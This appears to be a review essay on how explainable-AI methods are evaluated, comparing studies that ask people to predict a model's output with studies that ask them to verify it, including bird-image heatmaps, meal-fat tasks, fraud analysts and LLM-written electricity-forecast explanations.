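In an example from Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives Ulm as his birthplace. The reader can use the sentence to confirm the answer. But the sentence doesn't have to reflect how the model reached that answer, and it doesn't help the reader predict what the model will answer next.

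Suppose such a model is right on 80 of 100 questions, and that the highlighted sentence supports the answer only when the answer is right. A careful reader accepts the 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Now give the same reader Hase and Bansal's forward test. The reader has learned where Einstein was born, but not which new questions the model will get wrong, so the simulation gain should be close to zero. (Showing the sentences during the test would raise the score, but only through label leakage.)

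Checking a model's output is a different ability from predicting it, because predicting requires a person to anticipate the model's mistakes, while a checker is shown the output. Speith and colleagues note that people can recognise a bad output without being able to predict it, and they rank assessing as generally less demanding than predicting. If they are right, being able to predict a model's output isn't a minimum requirement for catching its errors.

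There is some evidence that explanations that let people verify an AI's answer improve real decisions. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 combinations of study and task in which people made decisions with an AI's advice. They judged that the explanations let people verify the answer in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score were enough to produce the improvement without an explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the combinations themselves after the results were published, which makes such a neat match suspicious, but it fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

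The conditions of the curve experiment weaken the defence further. Chen and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that an explanation derived only from the model can help people who know nothing about the task predict the model's output, but can't help them spot errors once they can see the predicted label. They give the example of an alien who can't read human languages and has to sort articles by topic. If the model highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of symbols to sport, but can't tell whether that link is correct.

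Participants looking at the curves were in much the same position as the alien. The researchers had deliberately removed any knowledge of the subject, which made the test of prediction clean but also took away what people normally use to catch a mistake. An explanation that fails this test might still help a doctor who knows what a tumour looks like. Fok and Weld mention a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan while highlighting something outside the lung. A doctor who sees this has good reason to distrust the diagnosis, even without being able to predict the model's output for the next patient. The diagnosis could still be correct, so the doctor would need to re-examine the scan.

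Knowledge of the subject can also mislead people. In the hotel-review task, the word "Chicago" counted towards the label "deceptive". The word was a useful clue, as Chen and colleagues explain, because the invented reviews were about Chicago hotels and people who make up a stay tend to leave out details such as the street. But many people would think a city's name irrelevant and might reject the label for that reason. Highlighting the word could make a participant better at predicting the model's output but worse at judging whether its labels are right.

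## Both tasks tried on the same explanations

If highlighting "Chicago" can help people predict a model while misleading them about its labels, the explanation that looks best may depend on the task, and a researcher who ran only one task could recommend the wrong explanation. A few studies have tried the same explanations under more than one task. The explanations ranked in much the same order when people had to work out what a system's rule implied in every task. The order sometimes changed when people had to judge whether a prediction was true in one of the tasks, but the researchers had changed other things along with the task.

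### Longer and shorter lists of rules

Lage and colleagues made the most closely controlled comparison of the two tasks, in their experiments with aliens. Every participant answered simulation, verification and counterfactual questions about the same kind of rule list. Verification meant checking only whether a recommendation was consistent with the rules. The counterfactual question changed one fact about the alien and asked whether its satisfaction with the recommendation would change. Lage and colleagues ran each experiment once with foods and once with medicines, in case people behaved differently when more seemed to be at stake. They recruited 900 online workers and kept 367, mostly dropping people who had failed the practice questions.

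One experiment varied the length of the list, from two lines to ten. Another varied the number of new concepts, which are combinations of conditions that the rules refer to repeatedly. The last varied how often the same condition appeared. The table compares the other two tasks with simulation. The times cover only correct answers, and an odds ratio of 2 means participants gave twice as many right answers per wrong one as in simulation.

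| Experiment | Verification: extra time | Counterfactual: extra time | Verification: odds ratio | Counterfactual: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, foods | 4.1 s | 13.7 s | 1.6 | 0.18 |
| Concepts, foods | 15.4 s | 19.9 s | 1.7 | 0.46 |
| Repetition, foods | 13.7 s | 16.6 s | 1.2 | 0.51 |
| Length, medicines | 10.5 s | 21.0 s | 2.5 | 0.24 |
| Concepts, medicines | 16.3 s | 8.6 s | 1.9 | 0.69 |
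| Repetition, medicines | 13.0 s | 20.3 s | 1.2 | 0.34 |

Verification took longer than simulation in all six experiments, but people got slightly more of the answers right. If 90% of simulation answers were right, an odds ratio of 2.5 would correspond to about 96% right, and one of 0.18 to about 62%. Most of the differences in accuracy between verification and simulation are too small to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. They may also come from the answer format, because guessing would get half of the yes-or-no verification questions right, while simulation required participants to tick suitable items on a list. Question order may also have had a small effect on the times, because participants always answered a verification question first, then a simulation question and then a counterfactual one.

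More complex lists took longer to use in all three tasks. Each new concept added about 6 seconds and each extra line about 1 second, while repeated conditions made little difference. Lage and colleagues were surprised that people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled a concept out in full than when they gave it a name. Based on these results, a researcher would choose the same lists whichever task they ran.

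That conclusion rests mostly on the graphs, because the statistical model assumed that complexity had the same effect in every task and so couldn't be used to test whether the effect differed. The agreement is also unsurprising, because if verifying a recommendation means simulating first and then checking, anything that slows down simulation will slow down verification too.

### Choosing a restaurant for five friends

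*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) used more familiar material. Its 271 participants saw how five friends had rated ten restaurants and which restaurant a system recommended to the group. Depending on the participant, the system chose the restaurant with the highest total rating, the highest minimum rating, or the most ratings above 3. Some participants saw only the ratings and the recommendation. Others also saw a sentence explaining the choice, either alone or with a bar chart.

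After six practice scenarios, participants answered two questions of each kind. In the error-detection questions, they saw a recommendation and said whether it was correct. The only correct restaurant was the one the system's rule would pick, so participants were again checking the recommendation against a rule.

| Explanation | Simulation | Counterfactual | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 52% | 82% |
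| Sentence | 81% | 54% | 91% |
| Sentence and chart | 74% | 53% | 84% |

The order is the same in every column, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Waterschoot and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the explanations on the combined score, and only one or two points separate the chart from no explanation. The same people also answered all three kinds of question, so if the group that saw the sentence happened to be more able, it would have come out ahead on every task.

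Error detection seems to be the easiest task, but its questions had two possible answers and the others had at least four. A simple correction for guessing is

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

In the group without an explanation, correcting for chance gives (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.64 for error detection and (0.73 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.64 for simulation with four options. Guessing could therefore explain the whole difference in raw accuracy between the two tasks in that group.

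Which task is harder seems to depend on the material. People here took about 38 seconds per question to detect errors and about 53 to simulate, whereas Lage and colleagues found verification slower than simulation in the alien experiments. Perhaps people could reject a restaurant as soon as they found a better one, but had to compare all of them to choose the best.

### Predicting an answer and predicting a mistake

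Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked some participants to predict a model's exact answer to a question about a photograph, and others to predict whether its answer would be right. The second task depends on the correct answer as well as on what the model would say, but it isn't verification, because participants never saw the answer they were judging.

Someone who always said the model would be right would have scored 58.3%. Participants without practice scored 62.7%, and those who had practised with feedback scored about 13 points higher. The heatmaps and confidence levels that hadn't helped people predict the model's answers made no statistically significant difference here either. Since neither task showed a clear benefit from these explanations, the results leave open whether the two tasks would rank useful explanations in the same order.

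The heatmaps did contain some information about the model's mistakes. A small neural network trained on the questions and the heatmaps from GradCAM, one of the methods tested, predicted those mistakes with 73% accuracy. A similar network given features of the photographs instead of the heatmaps reached 65%. People who had practised without explanations already reached about 76%, so they may have had little left to learn from the heatmaps. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

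### Four explanation methods in *HIVE*

Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies for *HIVE*, with 50 participants in each. They compared four methods:

- GradCAM, which makes heatmaps for an existing classifier
- BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of an image and shows that evidence as a heatmap
- ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with patches from training images
- ProtoTree, which makes such comparisons one after another in a decision tree

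In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the model's prediction, but not the name of the predicted class. They said whether they thought the prediction was correct and how confident they were. The model was right on five of the ten photographs.

In the distinction task, participants saw four unnamed candidate classes, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the true class. For GradCAM and BagNet, Kim and colleagues added an output-prediction question, in which participants had to pick the class the model had chosen from the same four. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time on both questions.

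These are the results for photographs of birds:

| Measure | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: right predictions accepted | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Agreement: wrong predictions accepted | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Distinction: correct when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Distinction: correct when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |
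| Output prediction: correct when the model was right | 69.2% | 50.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Output prediction: correct when the model was wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | not tested | not tested |

The agreement results are easier to compare as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right predictions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. Balanced accuracy is 59.8% for ProtoPNet, 59.0% for BagNet, 52.6% for GradCAM and 51.6% for ProtoTree, where guessing gives 50%. GradCAM is third of four here, but it is first by a wide margin in the distinction task, at least on the photographs that the model got right. A researcher would therefore choose ProtoPNet or BagNet after running only the agreement task, but probably GradCAM after running only the distinction task.

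The reversal is less certain than it looks in the table. GradCAM's lead in the distinction task is too large to be due to chance, but by a rough calculation from the spread of the scores, chance could just about explain its deficit of 6 or 7 points in the agreement task. Kim and colleagues also tested GradCAM and BagNet on photographs of everyday objects, where GradCAM did better in both tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 57.8%, against 50.8% for BagNet. When the model was right, people picked the true class 51.2% of the time with GradCAM and 38.4% with BagNet.

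The heatmaps also differed slightly between the two tasks, as Kim and colleagues explain in the supplementary material for *HIVE*. For the agreement task, they scaled the colours of each heatmap separately, so a heatmap showed strong colours even if the evidence was weak. For the distinction task, they scaled the four heatmaps together, so a class with less evidence looked paler. Participants could therefore look for the reddest heatmap. With BagNet, this should reveal the output, since the model chooses the class with the most evidence, but participants identified the model's choice only 50.4% of the time even when the model was right. With GradCAM, the colours were probably a useful clue too.

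The GradCAM scores fit this account. When the model was wrong, people found the true class 26.4% of the time, close to guessing, but identified the model's prediction 53.6% of the time. Many seem to have found the class the model predicted, which was the correct answer in the distinction task only when the model was right. If so, GradCAM's lead in that task comes partly from label leakage and is weak evidence that people can catch the model's mistakes.

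ProtoPNet participants had no comparable clue. Kim and colleagues removed ProtoPNet's similarity scores and weights to see which patches people themselves considered similar. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hides these values and sorts the prototypes by class, although many such models don't classify images that way. The objection matters for the ranking because these values would have helped people see which class ProtoPNet predicted, as the colours did for GradCAM.

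### Why people accepted predictions they couldn't see

People shown GradCAM explanations accepted wrong predictions about birds almost as often as right ones. They can't have been copying a species name, because there was no name on the screen. Kim and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, meaning that people given an explanation tend to believe the prediction, but their data are also consistent with other causes.

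Some participants may have said "correct" when they had no reason to say anything else. Kim and colleagues didn't include a group without explanations, reasoning that with the names hidden, such a group would have had no relevant information. The group would probably have done no better than chance, but its answers would have shown how often people accept a prediction they know nothing about. Without that figure, it is unclear whether the heatmaps increased acceptance.

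The participants also had very little to go on. They could see a bird and a heatmap, but not which species the model had predicted, and the same heatmap might look reasonable for many species. In another version of the study, Kim and colleagues added three photographs of the predicted species:

| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
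| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| GradCAM with photographs | 83.2% | 63.2% | 60.0% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 59.0% |
| BagNet with photographs | 83.6% | 55.6% | 64.0% |

The photographs mainly led people to accept more of the correct predictions. Participants still accepted most of the wrong ones, perhaps because a good classifier tends to confuse species that look alike. The photographs also brought GradCAM level with ProtoPNet, whose explanations always include photographs of the predicted class. ProtoPNet's lead in the original agreement task may have come from those photographs rather than from its way of explaining a decision.

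Another possibility is that people accepted a prediction whenever its heatmap fell on the bird. The hottest point lay inside the bird's outline for 92% of right predictions and 83% of wrong ones, so a participant who followed this rule would have accepted most mistakes. However, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence and how well a heatmap covered the object. This counts against the idea but doesn't rule it out, because a correlation is hard to detect when most heatmaps cover the object reasonably well.

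### A pilot with two different winners

Tomczyk and colleagues used both tasks in their pilot study with 33 people. They compared GradCAM with ProtoViT, PDiscoFormer and their own IsoPartFormer, three classifiers that explain a decision by pointing to parts of the image. Each participant judged three bird photographs per method in each task, so each score is based on 99 answers. As in *HIVE*, the agreement task hid the name of the predicted species.

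The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals:

| Method | Agreement: balanced accuracy | Distinction: picked the true species | Distinction: picked the model's species |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 64.6% (56–73) | 40.4% (31–49) | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 54.7% (45–65) | 39.4% (31–46) | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 50.8% (41–60) | 25.3% (18–33) | 33.3% |
| IsoPartFormer | 53.4% (44–63) | 43.4% (33–53) | 51.5% |

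GradCAM did best in the agreement task, where people judged whether a prediction was correct, and IsoPartFormer did best on both measures from the distinction task. The main text of the paper reports only the distinction results. The agreement results are in the supplementary sections.

The pilot is too small to show which method is better at either task. In the agreement task, the intervals for GradCAM and IsoPartFormer overlap. Tomczyk and colleagues give no intervals for how often people picked the model's species, but if we treat each method's 99 answers as independent, the 13-point gap between 51.5% and 38.4% has a margin of error of about 14 points. When participants tried to name the true species, which was the question they were asked, IsoPartFormer led GradCAM by only three answers out of 99 (p = .81). The only clear difference that Tomczyk and colleagues report is IsoPartFormer's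 lead over PDiscoFormer on that question (p = .02), and they did not correct for the six comparisons they made.

The reversal is better supported than either gap on its own, because the two gaps point in opposite directions. By the same rough arithmetic, chance would produce a reversal this large between two given methods about one time in a hundred. But a reader could have noticed a reversal in any of six pairs of methods. The reversal also becomes much weaker if we score the distinction task by the true species.

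Kim and colleagues tested GradCAM on the same collection of bird photographs, and its ranking changed in the other direction. In *HIVE* it did poorly in the agreement task and best in the distinction task. In the pilot it was first in the agreement task and second at picking the true species. When the model was right, people using GradCAM picked the true species 71.2% of the time in *HIVE* and 49.0% in the pilot. The methods compared with GradCAM, the classifiers and the instructions all differed between the studies, so these results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to believe that either task generally favours heatmaps.

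### Rankings can change even when the label stays hidden

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence that the task matters. They argue that comparing ready-made methods such as LIME and Anchor doesn't show why one works better, so the comparison can't be used to predict which will work best on the next task. They instead built explanations to have particular properties. Each explanation was a set of weights for the features of an input. A faithful explanation accurately reflects what the model used to decide, and a robust one changes little when the input changes slightly.

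Nofshin and colleagues tested these explanations on simulated users and then on people. Faithfulness mattered for forward simulation and for spotting whether the AI had relied on a forbidden feature, such as an applicant's gender, while robustness mattered for counterfactual simulation. A likely reason is that participants in a counterfactual task must apply an explanation of one input to a slightly different one, so the explanation is useful only if it still holds there.

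Hase and Bansal's results are similar, though with wide margins of error. Their prototype method ranked last of five in forward simulation and first in counterfactual simulation. The best method can also differ between studies of the same task. Nofshin and colleagues note that in another study, LIME was best for counterfactual simulation.

The best explanation can differ between forward and counterfactual simulation, even though both hide the output that participants have to predict. So if explanations rank differently in a simulation task and a verification task, researchers can't assume that showing the output caused the difference.

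### What else changed with the task

To find out whether showing the label changes the ranking, a researcher would have to change that and nothing else. None of the studies that paired a prediction task with a checking task did so:

| Study | Output shown in the checking task? | Checked against | Other differences between the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues | Yes | The rules | Answer format, fixed order of questions |
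| Waterschoot and colleagues | Yes | The system's rule | Number of possible answers |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | No | The true answer | Photographs, participants, number of possible answers |
| Kim and colleagues | No | The true class | Participants, number of explanations, colours of the heatmaps |
| Tomczyk and colleagues | No | The true species | Number of explanations |

None of these studies compared simulation with verification in the sense of judging whether a visible output is correct. Some showed people the output but asked them to check it against a rule, while others asked whether the output was correct but kept it hidden. The results give good reason not to assume that a ranking of explanations on one task will hold on another, but they can't show how the ranking would change if people could see the output whose correctness they were judging.

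The number of explanations on the screen is probably the most important of the other differences. In the agreement task, participants decide whether a single explanation is good enough, so the result depends on how readily they say yes. In the distinction task they choose one of four, so a tendency to say yes doesn't help. Kim and colleagues introduced the distinction task partly for this reason. But the distinction task also gives people more information, because they can see what the explanation would look like for three other classes. A heatmap that covers the whole bird may not help by itself but may be useful when shown next to three paler ones.

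## What hiding the prediction costs in realism

A study's ecological validity depends on the use the researcher has in mind. A simulation task is not much like the work of a doctor who reads a model's diagnosis and then chooses a treatment. It is much closer to the position of someone whose loan application a bank's system has refused. In an example from Nofshin and colleagues, that person has to work out what to change so that a future application succeeds. Nobody can show them the system's answer to an application they haven't written yet, so a hidden output is realistic for them.

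Critics of simulation tasks usually have someone like the doctor in mind. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that people rarely have to predict a model's output outside experiments. They think this ability is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve someone's decisions. Baer and colleagues concede in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that success at simulation does not necessarily lead to better decisions, but they defend prediction as a minimal requirement.

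### Which differences come from hiding the label

The missing label is only one of several ways in which a typical simulation task departs from real decisions made with an AI's help:

| Difference from real use | Does it follow from hiding the label? |
|---|---|
| Participants can't see the prediction | Yes |
| The explanation can't mention the prediction | Yes, or it would leak the label |
| Participants have to attend to the explanation | Partly |
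| The aim is to match the model, not to be right | No, although this aim makes sense only with the label hidden |
| Participants have no expertise, little at stake and no time pressure | No |

Hiding the prediction also changes the explanation. A bank employee might read "refused because of two missed payments", but a participant who has to predict the decision can be told only "two missed payments". People may react differently to the two versions.

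Hiding the prediction only partly forces participants to attend to the explanation. Since they can't copy a label, they need some other basis for their answer, and the explanation is the obvious one. But they can also answer the question themselves and assume that the model agrees, as many did in the experiments by González and colleagues. Researchers can also hide the label without asking about the model, as Kim and colleagues did in *HIVE* when they asked participants for the true class.

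Studies that show people the AI's advice use unrealistic participants just as often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews experiments on how people rely on AI, and 20 of the 22 used lay people or online workers. In 45% of them, the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise, and about a third used a simulated AI instead of a real one. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of participants who decided on college admissions but had no such role in real life. According to the survey, people with no stake in a task put in less effort, so they don't behave as the intended users would. A simulation task run with professionals under time pressure would be more realistic in that respect than many assisted decision tasks.

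### One set of meals, two favourites

Critics most directly cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that used pictures of plates of food. One group predicted a simulated AI's answers about fat content, and another gave their own answers after seeing the AI's. Everyone who saw explanations was shown four similar plates as examples for half of the 24 pictures and a list of ingredients for the other half. The AI was wrong about six of the 24.

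Buçinca and colleagues analysed 183 people in the simulation task and 102 in the decision task, of whom 65 saw explanations. Only the last three rows of the table depend on the participants' accuracy, which means matching the AI in the simulation task and being right about the plate in the decision task. An asterisk marks figures calculated from the published ones.

| | Simulation: examples | Simulation: ingredients | Decision: examples | Decision: ingredients |
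|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Accuracy overall | 64% | 64% | 74%* | 73%* |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 72%* | 72%* | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's output preferred and trusted the examples, while people who had to make the decision preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. Predictions were equally accurate with both. But when the AI was wrong, people making the decision did better with the examples (p = .01), even though they trusted them less.

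Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. In the simulation task, 61% of participants said the ingredient lists took more thought. If people have to work through an explanation, they may well prefer the easier kind. In the decision task, they could skip that work and accept the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that many did so when they saw a list of ingredients. They also suspect that explanations that looked demanding may have made the AI seem more competent.

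Examples seem to have made people somewhat better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, as well as more suspicious. Participants accepted 78% of the right recommendations and 37% of the wrong ones when they saw examples, compared with 81% and 52% when they saw ingredients. That gives a d′ of about 1.1 for examples and 0.8 for ingredients. We can't tell whether examples reduced over-trust or ingredient lists increased it, because Buçinca and colleagues don't report how the 19 people who saw only the recommendation did when the AI was wrong. Overall, those 19 were right 68% of the time, six points less than people who saw explanations. Copying every recommendation would have scored 75%, slightly more than either group that saw explanations.

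### How much of the conclusion survives

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that results from simulation tasks may not predict results from real decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues go further and cite the experiment as having shown that performance at simulation didn't predict how much explanations helped with the decision, but the experiment's design doesn't support a claim that strong.

The simulation task showed participants the plate's true fat content. Since the AI was right about 18 of the 24 plates, someone who always repeated the true answer would have predicted its output correctly 75% of the time, but participants did so only 64% of the time. They expected the AI to give the true answer for 72% of the plates it got right and about 60% of those it got wrong, so they had only a slight idea of when it would fail. Equal scores for the two explanations may just mean that people learned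 little about the AI's output from either.

This also casts doubt on the effort explanation. Buçinca and colleagues write that people couldn't complete the simulation task without engaging with the explanations, but people could easily bypass them by giving the true answer. The simulation session averaged 7 minutes, or about 18 seconds per plate including the questionnaires, and the decision session averaged 10 minutes, or 25 seconds per plate. If the simulation task forced people to think harder, they did so in less time per plate. Pay may have contributed, because it was about $17 an hour for the simulation task and $30 for the decision task.

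The explanations also differed slightly. In the simulation task, participants read that the AI knew the fat content of four similar plates. In the decision task, they read that these plates did (or didn't) have at least the given share of fat, so the examples explicitly supported the recommendation. The researchers could hardly have avoided this, because the second wording would have revealed the AI's answer in the simulation task. But since the wording changed along with the task, either could have changed people's preferences.

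A small follow-up study suggests that wording alone doesn't explain the results. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. They saw the recommendation and the same wording as the online participants, yet eight of them preferred the examples, as people had in the simulation task. Buçinca and colleagues argue that talking through each decision made participants pay attention to the explanations. That would explain the result, though students in a laboratory differ from online workers in many other ways. Many of the eleven also said that examples made mistakes easier to spot, but they agreed with more of the mistaken recommendations when these came with examples, the opposite of the online result.

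Buçinca and colleagues reran both online experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, including the reversal in ratings. So it would be unwise to choose the explanation for a decision tool by asking people in a simulation task which one they would like.

The evidence about accuracy is weaker. The simulation task detected no difference between the two kinds of explanation, but a difference appeared in people's decisions when the AI was wrong. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that chance would produce a mismatch that large only a few per cent of the time. Because the experiment compared only two kinds of explanation, it can't show how often a ranking from one task would hold in the other.

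### Whether people read explanations they could ignore

A larger study supports the idea that people skip explanations when a recommendation is on the screen. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed responses from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave a first answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw which facts had counted most in the AI's suggestion, shown as highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or a text.

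In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling people to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the hidden instruction. In 45% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and its explanation.

The 87% probably exaggerates how little people read. The hidden instruction was in the explanation for the easiest student, where the AI's suggestion matched every participant's first answer, so they had little reason to look further. When the AI disagreed with them, people took about twice as long over their second answer. They also did the task reasonably well. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion, close to the 73% they would have got by copying it, and people who answered within two seconds were no less accurate than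 those who took longer.

Taking in more information didn't always help people. Participants paid attention to the text longest, about four times as long as to a suggestion with no explanation. When people with no experience with AI disagreed with the AI, the text led them to switch to the AI's answer 77% of the time if it was right and 73% of the time if it was wrong. They had evidently noticed the text, but it hardly helped them decide when to follow the AI.

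With a simulation task, Spillner and colleagues would have found out whether people could learn something about the AI from each explanation format, but they would have missed that many people wouldn't look at the explanations.

### Fraud analysts and real transactions

Participants with expertise might take explanations more seriously. Two studies tested this with the same three professional fraud analysts, who review online purchases for a large retailer. A model gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer's system approves purchases below 500 and rejects those above 617, and the analysts review most of those in between. The analysts therefore see a score that reflects the model's uncertainty and have no clear prediction to copy.

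Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts the transaction data alone, then the data with the score, and finally the data with the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six facts with the largest weights according to one of three weighting methods, LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. The researchers chose the transactions so that half were fraudulent.

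Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' job. They kept the actual 15% fraud rate among reviewed transactions and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one that listed random facts and one that listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds on the timestamp.

| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: accuracy recalculated for 15% fraud | 2022: accuracy | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: seconds per case |
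|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random facts | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant facts | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the first study, the analysts were most accurate without AI. Seeing the score made them less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover part of the loss. In the second study, the score made them faster and more accurate, and adding explanations slowed them down without improving their accuracy.

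The fraud rate accounts for some of this. The recalculated column shows how the analysts in the first study would have done if only 15% of the transactions had been fraudulent and they had still caught the same share of fraud and blocked the same share of honest customers. They do slightly better with explanations than with the data alone, but the score still appears to make their decisions worse, so something else must have changed between the studies. When they saw the score, the analysts blocked 20% of honest customers in the first study and 12% in the second. They may have judged differently because fraud was rarer, because they could now pass on doubtful cases, or because they had more experience with the set-up.

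Accuracy is a poor measure here because an analyst who approved every transaction would be right 85% of the time, more than any figure in the 2022 column. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. In their formula, approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value, and blocking an honest one costs 0.8 times its value. By this measure, neither the score nor any of the explanations clearly changed the result.

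The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions when they saw only the data and score, and of 27% to 36% when they also saw a genuine explanation. They rated the information quality of the fake explanations much lower, but their decisions with them were about as good as with the genuine ones.

These results are less conclusive than they sound. The analysts went through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the fake ones last, so practice could have hidden differences between them. The results are also imprecise. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a range for the revenue lost in each condition. Together, these ranges imply that SHAP could have reduced the loss by about 2 percentage points or increased it by about 3. Either would matter to a retailer that loses about 9%.

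Neither study asked the analysts to predict the model's output, so the two studies can't show whether simulation results would have carried over. Both showed real analysts the score and still reached different conclusions, so showing the prediction is not enough to make a test realistic.

### Well-written explanations of electricity forecasts

Language models can turn a list of weights into fluent prose, which might make explanations more useful to people who would otherwise skip them. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations in *Quality Without Usefulness*. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote them from the SHAP weights of a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. In an earlier study, explanations produced by the same process had scored highly on qualities such as coherence and plausibility.

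The same two language models then took the place of human readers and made 2,730 judgements. The results that follow therefore show how language models respond to explanations, and both models were old by 2026.

| Task | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast changes if the input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
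| Estimate the error after studying five other weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Accept a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Reject a forecast made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Lukassen and colleagues call the first task "forward simulatability", but it is a graded form of verification, because the judges saw the forecast and had to say how far off it was. They chose between four sizes of error and were right less often than if they had always chosen "medium", which would have been correct 48% of the time. When judges do this badly, it is hard to show that a text helps them.

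The second task is a true counterfactual simulation. The text made no clear difference to it and, if anything, helped slightly. But when the researchers corrupted the data to show low electricity use in past winter weeks and high use in summer weeks, the text described the figures as if they made sense, and it halved the share of bad forecasts that the judges caught.

The table's two reliability rows show that, without the text, the judges accepted 95% of the normal forecasts and 70% of the corrupted ones. With it, they accepted 98% and 85%. The d′ is about 1.1 in both cases, so the judges seem to have been about as good at telling the forecasts apart with the text, but more willing to accept both kinds. Lukassen and colleagues instead describe this as a reduced ability to flag unreliable forecasts. For a household or a power company the practical result is the same, because more bad forecasts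 get through.

So an explanation that does no harm in a simulation task can still increase over-trust when the prediction is visible, at least among language models. In another part of the study, reading a text about the wrong week made the judges more confident, to about the same level as reading one about the right week. Shymanski and colleagues found a similar pattern for satisfaction among people, but that doesn't show that people generally react like these judges. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) compares language models with published results on when people rely on an AI's partial answer. Even Mistral Small, one of the closest matches, was off by 8.3 percentage points in estimating how much people's reliance changed from one subject to another. The paper concludes that the models tested can't replace measurements with people.

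### What an explanation can convey and what people take in

The argument for hiding the label is that researchers can't tell how informative an explanation is unless people use it. Nofshin and colleagues chose tasks that people couldn't do well without the explanation, to isolate the effect of its content. If the label is shown and the explanation makes no difference, the explanation may be uninformative, or people may not have read it.

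The argument against hiding the prediction is that it forces people to read the explanation, while people in a real job can skip it. An explanation that works only when people have to read it may do nothing for a busy analyst, and the result for the 87% who missed a plain instruction suggests that designers can't count on careful reading. Forcing attention can also make an explanation that takes a lot of effort to use look more useful than it would be in practice. In the fraud study, analysts spent 6 to 16 more seconds on each case when they saw a genuine explanation.

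The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about which failure worries them most. The fraud study gives some idea of which failure occurred. Martin and colleagues trained simple machine learning models to detect fraud from exactly what the analysts had seen. Analysts may get bored or skip the explanation, but a model processes all of its input, so its results are a rough test of whether that input contained useful information. With the data and score alone, the models would have lost 9.7% of revenue. With explanations, they would have lost between 7.1% and 10.3%, depending on the method, and the margins of error were too wide to show that any method helped.

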